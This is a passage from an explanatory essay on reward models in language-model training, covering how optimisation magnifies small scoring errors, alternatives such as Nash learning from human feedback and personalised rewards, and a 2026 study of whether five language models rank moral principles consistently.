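Developers use the reward model to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response y is

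$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where π_base is its original probability, r is its score, and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose two responses are equally good and start out equally likely, but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.1 higher. With β at 1, the favoured response becomes 52% likely. With β at 10 it becomes 73% likely, and with β at 50 it becomes 99.3% likely. As a prediction of what people would choose, an error of 0.1 is barely noticeable. As a training target it can almost eliminate a response that people like just as much.

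This gets worse as training explores more responses, because the highest score then tends to include a larger error. If ten responses are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-scoring one will be overrated by about 0.15 on average. With 1,000 responses, it will be overrated by about 0.32.

A language model generates its own options, so it can drift towards responses unlike any that people judged. A kidney model is at less risk of this because it can only rank the patients on the list. Suppose people preferred 300-word answers to 100-word ones in a survey that contained nothing longer. A score that rises linearly with length would keep rewarding longer answers even after people stopped preferring them. A neural network could learn that the benefit levels off, but only if the data included answers long enough to show it.

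Accuracy on held-back comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how safely a system can optimise a score. For example, everyone prefers D to C, but the pooled model scores C about 0.02 points higher. That looks like a near-tie, but a system that always picks the higher score would choose C every time. Halpern and colleagues also cite work showing that strong optimisation can amplify majority views and reduce the variety of responses, even when the reward supports a broader range.

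### Alternatives to a single score

A system could instead keep people's pairwise preferences without converting them into scores. This avoids an arbitrary choice when majority preferences form a cycle. For example, if three equal groups of people rank three responses X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

Nash learning from human feedback treats the choice of response as a game between two policies, won by the one whose response people prefer. It aims for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the circular example, that policy gives each response a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about the worst-case ratio of the total utility that was possible to the total a policy achieves. When people's choices are very sensitive to differences in utility, this ratio can be about twice as large for standard reward learning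 as for the Nash method, or larger. No method that uses only anonymous pairwise choices has a better worst-case guarantee than the Nash method.

But this does little to help a minority. If one response beats all the others by a majority, the unpenalised method gives that response every time, even if 40% of people dislike it.

Other methods try to preserve the disagreement. A developer can train several reward models so that the share of models favouring each response matches the share of people who favour it. The system could then show people several answers, or pick one of the models at random for each conversation. Picking at random resembles using one person's weights at a time and gives minorities a more proportional say.

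Personalised models learn a reward for each user. There is rarely enough data to train a separate network for each person, so some methods learn a few common reward components from everyone and estimate how much weight each user puts on them. These methods still assume linear utility, because the components can be complicated functions of a response but each person trades them off at fixed rates. Personalisation also suits a chatbot's tone better than a kidney allocation policy, where one person's preference determines what happens to someone else.

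Halpern and colleagues' survey supports these alternatives mainly with theorems, which establish what each method can guarantee under stated conditions. The theorems don't show how much better a deployed system would treat the people it learned from.

### Do language models rank moral values consistently?

A reward model has a transitive ranking by construction, but the language model trained with it may not. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The models were given pairs of short descriptions, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being, and chose which was morally worse. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two presentation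 orders, which makes 60 sets of choices across the five models. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to answering "1" or "2" instead of repeating the questions.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices fitted a single ranking. Random choices would fit a ranking of seven principles in only about one set in 400. But the preferences were often weak. In only 8 sets, every choice agreed with one ranking at a probability of at least 90%. Only 13 sets fitted the general random utility model, in which choices come from a mixture of rankings. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking.

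Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. Some of these changes may be trivial, because a shift from 51% to 49% on one pair is enough to swap two principles. Others were large. At one severity level, Grok ranked harm to physical well-being as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

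Wasson and colleagues ran the models without reasoning, because the method needs the probability of an immediate answer. They queried the models between January and April 2026, and none is among the newest now. A model that reasons before answering may reach different conclusions, so the results may not hold for current systems when they reason first.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, the results for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, averaging created a ranking that matched none of the model's separate sets.

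| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 70% | 40% | A cycle |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% | A cycle |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% | A, then B, then C |

Averaging can sometimes uncover a real preference. If a model merely tends to pick whichever description comes first, averaging over both orders can cancel that tendency. The four averaged rankings were also very similar, with physical harm always worst and disloyalty always least bad, which would be unlikely if they contained no information. But people had rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts at every level, so the models may have been responding to the severity of the examples rather than the principles.

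Many people's combined answers can show a clear ranking that none of them holds. To find out whether its patients hold such a ranking, a hospital would need to collect several answers from each one and check each patient's answers for a consistent ranking before combining them.
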